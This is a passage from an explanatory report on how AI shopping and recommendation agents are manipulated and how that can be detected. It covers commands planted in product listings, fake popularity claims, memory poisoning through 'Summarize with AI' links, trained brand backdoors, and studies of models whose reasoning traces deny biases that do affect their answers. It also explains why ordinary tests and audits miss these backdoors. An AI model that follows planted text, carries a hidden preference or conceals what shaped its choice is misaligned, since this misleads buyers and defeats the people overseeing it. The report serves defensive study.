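| A made-up prestigious brand | False evidence | 86.5% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84.0% |
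| First or last place in the list | Presentation | 86.5% → 87.5% | 92.0% → 94.0% | 86.0% → 83.0% | 89.5% → 89.5% |

All four models could usually identify the best product, but did so much less often when a worse one was described as popular. The command halved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro but had no effect on its successor. The second result fits the near-total failure of hidden commands in SearchGEO. Small changes in the table mean little because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on unaltered shopping lists ranged from 72% to 94% between tests.

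Longer reasoning helped a model resist commands placed in product listings, but not false claims of popularity. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, a model of the same size trained to reason at length. When a listing contained a command to buy the wrong product, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 8.5% for Qwen and from 91% to 45% for DeepSeek. When the listing falsely claimed that the product was popular, accuracy fell to 66.5% for both.

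These effects depend on the options being close in quality. In the hiring cases, the best candidate met three criteria. When GPT-4o chose between that candidate and others who met two, an inserted command cut its accuracy from 85% to 61.5%. When the others met only one, accuracy stayed at 99%. Planted text is thus most useful to a seller whose product is already nearly as good as the best one.

Warning GPT-4o about such influences reduced the loss caused by false popularity claims in shopping from 19.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned two smaller models on 50 hiring cases with worked explanations, and resistance improved in most tests.

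### Where a product sits on the page

An option's position matters a great deal when the customer leaves the choice open, though it hardly mattered in BiasRecBench, where each request had a correct answer. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended choices in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* using ACES, a mock shop they built that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. They asked the agent to buy something suitable for a typical person. For each of eight product types, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

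From the agents' choices, they estimated how much each feature adds to a product's appeal *U*. The probability that an agent buys product *j* is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

*Uⱼ* is the sum of terms for the product's position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews, plus one for the product itself. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to *Uⱼ*, which multiplies its odds of being chosen over any given rival by *e*^1.224, or about 3.4.

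If position didn't matter, an agent would buy each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. Based on the published estimates, GPT-4.1 would buy the one at the top left 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured the top row, but less strongly, and leaned towards the right-hand columns. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price.

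These effects don't require anyone to deceive the agent. They also held when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data, so the screen layout does not explain them. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, but an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. All three models tested now have newer successors, so the particular numbers probably do not apply to current models, but the Gemini update is also a reason to expect new biases with each release.

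Badges also affected what the agents bought. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, a "sponsored" label lowered the rate to between 8% and 9%, depending on the model, and an "overall pick" label, which is the shop's own endorsement, raised it to between 20% and 43%. A shop that sold its endorsements would therefore have more influence over these agents than one that sold labelled adverts.

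Sellers control less of what an agent sees than the shop does, since the shop sets the order of products, but they can rewrite their own descriptions. When Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter produced large gains, up to 24 points for an iPhone case.

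### Using an agent's caution against rivals

The attacks on search agents described so far praise the attacker's product. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) tests one that makes rival products look dangerous, using newer models than most of the work above. The seller's listing truthfully states that the item is free of something that does not exist. An agent that looks the term up finds pages planted elsewhere on the web that falsely link it to harm, and then marks down every rival that does not carry the same statement. The listing contains no false claim and no attack on a competitor, so it can pass a shop's existing rules.

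The researchers gave agents lists of seven beauty products, food supplements, job adverts or rental homes and recorded whether the altered item reached the top two. The false warning worked on almost every model and category when it was placed before the list as if the user had supplied it. When it was returned as a search result after the list, it worked on Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro in most categories, but tended to do nothing or backfire on GPT 5.4 and the Grok models. Davidson and colleagues attribute the difference to training that teaches models to give search results less weight than the user's own words.

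The most exposed models were also among the most likely to look up the unknown term, and stronger models searched more than weaker ones from the same company. Searching makes an agent more thorough, but it also leads the agent to the planted page. The two attacks test different behaviours, which may explain why Claude's results here differ from the 0.0% in SearchGEO. In SearchGEO, Sonnet 4.6 refused to endorse an unfamiliar brand on suspicious evidence, whereas here a cautious model that takes the warning seriously helps the attacker. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different Claude models.

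The steering tests gave agents the planted result directly, and a separate test measured only whether agents would search for the term. Neither measured how often a live search would return the planted page, although the term is a made-up word with no competing results. The newest models tested include Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, whose makers have since released newer flagships. The results give little evidence of whether those are easier or harder to steer.

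### Planted text compared with a trained backdoor

| | Trained backdoor | Planted memory or document | Planted web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Poisoned examples that a developer accepts, or a model that others adopt | One interaction or link, or access to a firm's documents | A few pages, plus the work of getting them into search results |
| Reach | Every user of the poisoned model and its copies | One user, or everyone served by a shared store | Any agent that finds the page, whoever made its model |
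| Persistence | As long as the model stays in use, often through further training | Until someone deletes the entry or the system drops it | As long as the page appears in results |
| Removal | Retrain or replace the model | Find the entry and delete it | Remove or block the page, though the attacker can publish another |

For most sellers, the web page is the practical choice because it needs no access to training data and reaches commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. But it is less dependable than poisoning the training data. A poisoned shopping agent followed the sneaker rule in every test session after 40 poisoned traces, while the best attack in SearchGEO averaged 37% and failed completely on one model. An attacker using a web page also has to compete on every request with whatever honest pages the search returns, whereas an attacker who plants a memory needs to succeed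 only once.

A remedy for one kind of attack does not fix the others. Replacing a backdoored model removes the hidden rule in its weights but leaves any poisoned memory in place for the new model to read. Clearing the memory does not remove a rule in the weights. An altered chat template would survive both remedies if the firm kept using it.

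## What has been seen outside the laboratory?

Microsoft has found companies planting promotional text in the memories of AI assistants. Most other public cases involve chatbots recommending fake shops to customers. These are harder to interpret, because a chatbot can recommend a fake shop even when nobody has tampered with the model or written instructions for it.

### Promotion through an assistant's memory

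Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant, which may be Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok, with a request already filled in from the link. The visitor expects a request for a summary of the page, but the links that Microsoft describes also ask the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. This is an attempt at memory poisoning.

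The assistant receives the request as if the user had typed it. This probably helps the company, because models give more weight to text from users than to text from web pages.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts were only instructions to remember a site as worth citing. The most aggressive ones contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store. Making the buttons takes little skill, since free software and website plugins produce them.

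These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its demonstration uses an invented website and ends when that site appears among the assistant's saved memories. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Laboratory work such as *Hidden in Memory* suggests that false entries can influence later answers, but nobody has shown how often these buttons had that effect.

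Microsoft's count is also a poor guide to how common the practice is. It covers only links that appeared in email, so it misses buttons that appeared only on web pages. The search queries that Microsoft published for other security teams look for words such as "remember" and "trusted". If its researchers searched the same way, they would have missed prompts worded differently. Microsoft, which sells security software, concludes that the technique is already widespread. Finding 31 companies in 14 industries shows that unconnected businesses had the same idea, but not what share of businesses use it.

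### Cloned shops in ChatGPT's answers

In June 2026 Ask Silver, a British scam-checking service, found two copies of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website among the sources for a ChatGPT answer. The retailer had gone into administration in January and become part of Next, another British chain, so it no longer had its own website, though customers were probably still searching for one.

According to TechSpot, Anna Jones of Ask Silver told the Guardian that the model behind ChatGPT may have been "poisoned". In *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, Ask Silver and National Trading Standards, a British consumer-protection body, state more firmly that criminals are poisoning ChatGPT and other models. They also say that copycat sites get hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations and take payment for goods that never arrive.

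"Poisoning" has a looser meaning here than in the experiments on training data. TechSpot explains it as misleading content in the data a model relies on, which can include cloned web pages. A cloned shop can appear in an answer without being in the training data or containing any instruction to a model. If someone asks where to buy Russell & Bromley shoes and no official site exists, a search may return the clone as the closest match. According to Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026), OpenAI said it had removed the two sites from its search index. That remedy suits a search problem, because removing a page from an index would not remove anything the model had learned in training.

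Ask Silver documented cloned shops among ChatGPT's sources. The claim that criminals tampered with the model is an inference, as is the weaker claim that they built the clones with chatbots in mind. The same pages would also deceive people using an ordinary search engine. Tom's Guide calls fake stores in ChatGPT's answers largely a web problem, not an AI problem. Michael Vainshtein, co-founder of the security company Guardio, makes a similar point in Hayes's *AI Shopping Bots Are Falling for AI-Built Scam Stores*, listing search results, paid adverts, hacked websites and social media posts as ways fake shops reach both people and agents.

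However, deliberately planting false information can work on live products. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a champion hot dog eater, a claim he had made up to show that this was possible.

### How often chatbots show risky shops

The largest recent count of risky shops in chatbot answers comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands, including where to buy the brand, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are. A risky site appeared in 9% of the 6,795 answers. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. The Verge first reported the results in November.

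unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) lists 718 risky web domains out of 4,437, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. Podqi counted dead domains as risky because anyone could register one and open a fake shop there. The 9% therefore measures exposure to suspected fake or dead domains, and the share of answers that led to a working scam must be lower.

Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned about it. About one in twenty of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned in 24% of the cases where it showed such a site and Perplexity in 2%, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*. ChatGPT warned one user about cheap copies of Birkenstock sandals but then cited a dead domain with a Birkenstock-like name as a source.

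The pattern of errors suggests poor choice of sources. Questions about regional websites produced risky sites most often, in 16% of answers, including answers about some 40 brands that have no regional shop. A chatbot that looks for a French branch of such a brand can find only sites that falsely claim to be one. More than a third of the risky sites in answers to these questions had a country or region in their address. Questions about where to buy a brand produced risky sites in only 6% of answers, but just one of the 82 answers with risky sites carried a warning. Large brands, which have more genuine pages for a search to find, were affected about half as often as small ones.

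None of this requires a planted instruction, although one can't be ruled out. Podqi examined details such as each site's redirects, security certificate and prices, which can show that a shop is probably fake but not why a chatbot chose it.

Podqi has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells protection against fakes and one of the brands it tested, Madhappy, is a client. It chose the brands in advance, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and wrote the questions itself, so the rates do not apply to everyday shopping. The AI model that classified the sites also changed between the two rounds of testing. The three chatbots each gave the same number of answers and their rates average 9%, but Hayes gives an overall figure of more than 18% without explaining the difference.

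Two other companies ran similar counts. In July, the firm Searchable asked the same three chatbots more than 72,000 questions about British shops. About one in 15 answers that contained a web address pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Infobae gives Searchable's error rates as 10% for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. Perplexity also did worst in Podqi's test, but Gemini and ChatGPT were in the opposite order. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, by the security company Netcraft, reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses to questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. That rate is much lower than Podqi's, partly because dead addresses do not count as malicious and large companies have well-known official pages.

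### An offer that is too good to be true

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested what models buy, whereas Podqi measured what chatbots show. Manic gave invented shop catalogues to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and asked them to choose Christmas presents, in 6,156 runs on 14 and 15 November 2026. The Russian-language account, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), gives the method and detailed results.

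In 3,240 of the 6,156 runs, one product was a fake. It had a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost a quarter or a fifth of the usual price. One example was a $6 candle with 39,000 reviews, listed beside similar candles at $24 to $40. The models bought the fake in 1,202 of these runs (37%).

| What differed between runs | Share of runs in which the model bought the fake |
|---|---|
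| Request: choose a product, no preference stated | 19% |
| Request: choose the best product | 40% |
| Request: choose the best value for money | 53% |
| Fake listed first | 65% |
| Fake listed lower down | 34% |
| Model: Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Model: Gemini 4 Argon | 16% |
| Model: Claude Sonnet | 57% |
| Model: Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% |

The user's wording nearly tripled the rate. A cheap product with excellent reviews looks like what someone asking for good value wants, so the request pushed the model towards the fake. The effect of list position agrees with the mock-shop tests by Allouah and colleagues, in which agents also favoured certain places on the page.

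The models flagged the offer as suspicious in 315 runs, then bought it anyway in 137 of them and declined it in the other 178. Only ten runs included a question to the user, always about the details of the request and never about the price. Claude Opus 5.5 declined the fake in all 360 of its runs, so it must have done so at least 182 times without mentioning that the offer looked suspicious. A customer reading its answers would often not learn that the list had contained a fake.

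In separate runs without a fake, models chose the product rated 4.9 stars 78% of the time. Ratings influenced their choices far more than a genuine discount or a full refund guarantee did. That may help explain the fake's appeal, since inventing a rating costs a dishonest seller less than honouring a refund.

The 37% figure is weak evidence of how often agents buy from fraudsters in practice. Every shop was invented, no money was spent and each counted run contained a fake. Manic reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may have extra checks. The models saw only the catalogue, whereas a careful human buyer might look up the shop. The test is therefore better evidence of weaknesses in current commercial models than of what criminals are doing. The fake worked as false evidence,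 much as invented sales figures did in the tests by Tang and colleagues, and the test involved no backdoor or instruction.

### Backdoors in the weights

None of these cases is a confirmed example of someone altering a deployed model's weights to promote a product. NIST's list of real poisoning attacks contains nothing about product recommendations either.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Let *B* be the claim that some deployed model contains a commercial backdoor. Leaving aside false alarms, the odds of *B* after hearing no reports are

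$$\frac{P(B\mid \text{no report})}{P(\text{not } B\mid \text{no report})}=\frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)}\times P(\text{no report}\mid B)$$

The lack of reported cases is evidence against real backdoors only to the extent that someone would have found and published one. If the chance of that were one in ten, a person who started at even odds that a real backdoor exists would still put the probability at 47%. Nobody has measured the chance of discovery and publication, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

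Microsoft could find the memory prompts because they are readable text inside links, which a security team can search for by keyword. A rule stored in a model's weights leaves no such text, so an investigator would have to notice it in the model's choices. A paid backdoor could make those choices lopsided, but models also make lopsided choices without any attack. In a test described in Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, three Claude models each chose from the same 20 coffee products 50 times. Opus 5 picked one medium roast 48 times, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews.

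Shoppers are even less likely to notice a manipulated recommendation. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that when researchers asked AI tools the same question twice, roughly half of the suggested brands changed. A single odd recommendation therefore does not stand out. Those who hold the model's weights and training data are best placed to investigate, but a company that found a paid preference in its own model would have commercial reasons to remove it quietly.

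Another possible explanation for the lack of reported backdoor attacks is that few sellers need a backdoor, since promotional buttons and cloned shops are much easier to make.

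## Why do users and ordinary tests miss it?

A backdoored agent recommends a real product, handles other requests much as a clean agent would, and responds to trigger words that customers use anyway. Its reasoning trace may also leave out what decided the choice. These features make the attack harder to detect for customers, benchmarks, input filters and anyone who reads the trace.

### One plausible answer

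A customer who asks for sneakers and gets an Adidas pair has little reason to suspect anything. Suppose a brand normally receives 20% of the recommendations in a category and a backdoor raises that to 80%. By Bayes' rule, one recommendation of the brand multiplies the odds that the model has the backdoor by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the customer initially put the probability of a backdoor at one in 1,000, it should now be about one in 250. Five recommendations of the brand from separate requests would raise it to about half. But few people ask for the same thing five times, and a model with a strong bias toward the brand but no backdoor might give the same five answers.

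People also miss steering when researchers ask them directly about it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a Kindle book to receive afterwards. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones.

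| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

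Each participant's score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Detection accuracy is the average of these scores. Most of the failures came from people who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants reported any when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it also tried to hide the persuasion. Those who noticed bias usually named the right books.

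The chatbots followed instructions from the researchers and had no backdoor. The results may still overstate how often shoppers would notice a backdoor, because the survey prompted people to think about bias and because people could examine what the chatbots wrote to persuade them. The sneaker agent simply buys the shoes, so the shopper has no such text to examine. But people spending their own money may pay closer attention than people choosing a free book.

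Customer satisfaction would not reveal the steering either. Participants rated the chatbots above the search page, and after persuasion they were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. In a separate 2025 study of 179 people by Tang and others, summarised in *LLMAdBench* (2026), users often failed to recognise adverts in chatbot answers and sometimes preferred answers containing undisclosed adverts.

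### Normal scores on everything else

A general-knowledge test contains no requests for sneakers, so it never activates the sneaker backdoor. A shopping test might contain a few, but WebShop's reward does not depend on the brand.

Averaging also hides the loss on triggered requests. In the Query-Attack by Yang and colleagues, 50 poisoned traces cut the reward on sneaker requests by about 13 points. If sneakers made up 1% of a shopping test, the overall score would fall by only 0.13 points. Nobody would notice that drop, because adding 50 harmless traces to the same training data moved the score on ordinary shopping requests by about three points. A benchmark can still expose an attack that harms performance on ordinary tasks, as happened with some of Yang and colleagues' mixed-data models.

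### A trigger with nothing odd about it

Input filters look for text that seems out of place. When the trigger is an ordinary word such as "sneakers", the request that activates the backdoor looks like any other.

Looking for words that strongly change the model's answers is not much better. A tester would be suspicious if a nonsense string changed the recommended brand, but the word "sneakers" ought to change which brands appear, so a large effect doesn't show that the word triggers a backdoor.

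The agent's own text is also hard to screen. Yang and colleagues point out that the payload may be a short phrase inside a long thought, and a defender does not know which step it will appear in. In the sneaker attack, the phrase is the name of a well-known shoe brand, which would not look unusual in a search for shoes.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

The sneaker agent at least writes "Adidas" in its first thought, but a reasoning trace can omit the preference that shaped an answer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found this in other models, with preferences that nobody had planted, though its experiments don't measure how common backdoors are.

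The researchers wrote sets of prompts that differed in one detail that should not affect the answer. In one task, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that, because of a bet, a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate is above a threshold, and a bad cause will receive it otherwise. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so the estimates of a model unaffected by the bet would favor the good cause half the time. The estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

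No single answer shows whether the bet affected it, so Betley and colleagues estimated the share of affected answers from the totals:

$$p_{\text{biased}}=\frac{p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}}{1-p_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that match the model's preference, measured with and without the added detail. The formula assumes that affected answers always match that preference and that the rest follow the usual pattern. For the brand whose share rises from 20% to 80%, it gives (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 75%. The backdoor would determine three quarters of the answers in that category, but nobody could tell which ones.

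A language model then sorted the reasoning traces by whether they admitted the influence, raised it as a possibility, did not mention it or denied it. The researchers call an influence *covert* if a user who took the text at face value would believe the answer was unbiased. They matched the affected answers with the most candid traces first, which makes their estimates of covertness lower bounds. They give no single covert share, because it varied widely between models and tasks:

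- **Donation bet.** Qwen and Gemini models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause. Claude models often insisted that their estimates were honest while adjusting them towards it. The full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 almost always denied any influence and never admitted it.
- **Job offer.** A user weighing a move between two companies asked for relevant research. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. Every model except Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of runs. Fable 5 mentioned one in 57.6% of its summarised traces when Anthropic made the offer.
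- **Grading.** Coding agents picked the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labelled at random with the names of different models. On one of the two sets of questions, Claude Code chose answers labelled as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%. Neither it nor OpenAI's Codex told the user about the labels in any of the 250 runs per agent on each set.

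The grading task is the closest to shopping, since it is like comparing identical goods under different brand names. For that task, however, the researchers checked only what the agents told the user, not their reasoning traces.

Seeing the full reasoning trace may not help users. Companies often show only a summary, but in the donation task, the summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning were more candid than the full text. Betley and colleagues think the summaries sometimes included a connection to the bet that the full text left out. The final answers mostly omitted the bet.

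These results have limits. Some of the tasks are artificial, the preferences for a model's own company were mostly small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than other models. Reasoning traces may also be more revealing on hard problems, where a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, than on simple choices such as picking between sneaker brands.

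### Counting recommendations

Since a single answer or trace may reveal nothing, a tester has to compare many answers. Suppose the triggered category makes up 1% of all queries, and the brand's share there rises from 20% to 80%. Its share of all recommendations becomes

$$0.99\times 0.20+0.01\times 0.80=0.206$$

or 20.6%, compared with 20% before. A tester who sends *n* queries to the suspect model and *n* to a clean copy, then compares the brand's shares *p*₀ and *p*₁, needs roughly

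$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here *p̄* is the average of the two shares. Setting *z*_α/2 to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and setting *z*_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 20% from 20.6% takes about 70,500 queries per model. Only about 705 of those fall in the triggered category, and the rest add noise. Within that category, distinguishing 20% from 80% takes about ten queries per model, or a few more with an exact test.

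Ten queries are enough only if the tester already knows which category and brand to check. Otherwise, the tester has to work through a list of categories and brands. One set of queries about a category covers every brand in it, but each brand adds a comparison that could produce a false alarm. With 100 categories of ten brands each, a clean model would produce about 50 false alarms in 1,000 comparisons at the 5% level. The usual remedy, dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, requires more queries for each category. The table gives the number of queries needed per model for the same backdoor and for a weaker one.

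| What the tester does | Comparisons | Share rises from 20% to 80% | Share rises from 20% to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the right category and brand | 1 | 10 | 138 |
| Checks 100 categories, ten brands each | 1,000 | 3,200 | 42,300 |
| Checks 10,000 categories, ten brands each | 100,000 | 460,000 | 6.1 million |
| Samples all queries at random, for one known brand | 1 | 70,500 | 1.1 million |

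Checking 100 categories takes 320 times as much work as checking only the right one, but still far less than random sampling. The search works only if the list contains the trigger, and covering different wordings of each category makes the list much longer. For an agent, each query may also be a shopping session with many steps.

*Unknown Unknowns* describes the same problem with false alarms when language models search other models' answers for hidden agendas. If such agendas are rare, even a low false-alarm rate hides the real cases among false ones. The paper also reports that the same prompt did not bring out the behaviour every time, so trying each category once would not be enough.

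### No clean copy to compare with

All these figures depend on the tester having a clean copy of the model. Researchers have one because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a shop that pays for access to a commercial model does not. The company that trained the model may not have one either, if the training data was poisoned from the start. To make one, it would have to retrain without the poisoned examples, and it does not know which ones they are.

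Other models are poor substitutes for a clean copy of the model being tested. An unpoisoned Llama model named McDonald's in a third of its answers about fast food, and three Claude models given the same 20 coffees did not agree on a favourite. A tester who compared two such models could find a large, statistically significant difference even if neither had a backdoor. An earlier version of the same model is a closer match, but ordinary updates also change preferences. One update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference between the rows of a shop page.

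The lack of a neutral reference has already caused a dispute over bias that nobody planted. In one of Betley and colleagues' tasks, a user who is considering investing in a named AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. A commenter named Jasmine reanalysed the data under the *Value Leakage* post on the AI Alignment Forum. She found that Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic, although she thought Gemini had no stake in that company. She also found that the size of Claude's gap varied about fivefold across three wordings of the question. Without "a disinterested reference point", she argued, the gap could not count as a preference for Claude's own company.

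The researchers replied that two other tasks show the same preference less ambiguously, and conceded that three wordings are not much better than one. Jasmine's analysis is an informal comment, but her objection also applies to a shopping agent, whose favoured brand may simply be the one most models favour.

A test like Chu and Hou's, which presents identical products under different brand names, measures a model's brand preference without needing a clean copy of the model for comparison. To find out whether somebody planted that preference, the tester also needs evidence from the training data, the packaged files or the weights.

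## Which checks find a backdoor, and can it be removed?

A company that suspects a planted preference can examine the training data, the finished model, the agent's internal states or its answers. Researchers designed most available checks to find backdoors with an odd trigger or a fixed payload. A brand preference tied to an everyday topic has neither, so a check that catches other backdoors may miss it.

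### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether a language model can pick out poisoned examples in a training set. The poison plants a *secret loyalty*, a tendency to covertly advance one party's interests while otherwise behaving normally. Unlike a classic backdoor, which pairs a set trigger with a set output, a loyalty can appear in many situations and wordings, as a brand preference can. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme action, including violence, that would help one politician. The models did so only when the user already held such extreme views.

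For the data check, the poisoned conversations were mixed into ordinary chat records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 randomly drawn records from each mixture on how concerning they were, using a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the mixture | Poisoned records to expect among 100 | Records with the top rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
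| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger emphasise that one flagged record is enough to start an investigation, even at the lowest share of poisoned records. About 22 of the 300 records should have been poisoned, and the monitor gave only nine of them, roughly 40%, its top rating. It gave the same rating to about 2% of the clean records. At those rates, in the sneaker data with 50 poisoned traces, it would flag about 20 poisoned traces and 40 clean ones, which a person could check in a day. With only five poisoned traces, which already made the agent follow the rule in 37% of test sessions, it would flag about two poisoned traces and the same 40 clean ones.

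Those estimates are probably too generous for a commercial backdoor. A toxicity check, which Yang and colleagues recommend for outside traces, might catch a conversation that encourages political violence, but it wouldn't flag a shopping session that ends with a pair of Adidas sneakers.

Counting the brands bought in each product category is a more promising check than reading the traces. Untampered agents bought Adidas in at most 9% of sneaker sessions where the brand appeared in the search results. If honest traces follow the same pattern, the chance that five sneaker sessions from one supplier would all end in an Adidas purchase is at most 0.09⁵, or about six in a million. An attacker could make the pattern less obvious by including honest sneaker sessions, but those would also weaken the planted rule.

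The tally needs the right categories, and it cannot distinguish a planted imbalance from an accidental one, though the developer can rebalance the data in either case. Tallying suits a fine-tuning set of a few thousand traces but is much less useful for pretraining text, where heavy promotion of large brands is normal.

### Filtering product titles

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* describes a defence that tries to keep the trigger away from the poisoned model without changing the model itself. It is designed against BadRec, an attack in which a seller activates the backdoor by adding a mark to a product's title. The researchers trained a language model, P-Scanner, to detect text that doesn't belong in a title. The platform removes any item that P-Scanner flags before the recommender chooses.

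The researchers assumed that a defender wouldn't know the real trigger, so they had a second language model invent triggers, from single characters to whole sentences. They inserted these into clean titles to make training examples for P-Scanner. Then they trained the second model to produce more of the kinds of triggers that P-Scanner had missed, and retrained P-Scanner on those.

In tests on records of music, films and games, the filter cut the success rate of an attack that used a mark of a few characters from 96–100% to less than 0.1%. When no item carried a mark, the filter lowered the recommender's accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points, probably because it removed some legitimate titles.

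The researchers compared it with simpler defences:

- **A safety instruction.** Telling the recommender to beware of manipulation left the attack's success rate at 95% or more.
- **Rewriting every title.** This destroyed most marks and cut success to between 2% and 10%, but accuracy fell by 10 to 22 points because the rewriting also damaged honest titles.
- **An untrained language model as the filter.** It flagged so many ordinary titles that recommendations became much worse.

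P-Scanner depends on the trigger being out of place. It could not catch the sneaker backdoors, because "sneakers" and "Adidas" are both normal words in the title of a shoe. P-Scanner also has to be outside the attacker's control. The attacker in the researchers' scenario is an engineer at the platform, who might be able to exempt a trigger from the filter.

STRIP, an older defence, did worse in the same tests, but its method would be better suited to detecting a brand preference. It alters the customer's purchase history and checks whether the recommendation stays the same. An item that ranks first for every kind of customer is suspicious, even if its title looks ordinary. With STRIP in place, the BadRec attack still succeeded 46% to 85% of the time. A tester could similarly vary the size, colour and budget in requests to a shopping agent and check whether the brand ever changes. Some legitimate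 products would also be recommended each time because they suit nearly everyone.

### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually cannot see the data it was trained on. From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI in which teams competed to tell poisoned models from clean ones, first with image classifiers and later with language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

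Two approaches dominated the competition. One, *weight analysis*, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It doesn't depend on the form of the trigger or payload, so in principle it can find a backdoor that uses an ordinary word such as "sneakers". But it works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of comparable models, and the anomalies become harder to detect as models grow.

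In *trigger inversion*, the defender searches for an input pattern that reliably produces a suspicious output and treats a strong one as evidence of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme. It depends on the trigger being small and consistent, and they warn that it works poorly when the trigger looks like ordinary data, as a product category does.

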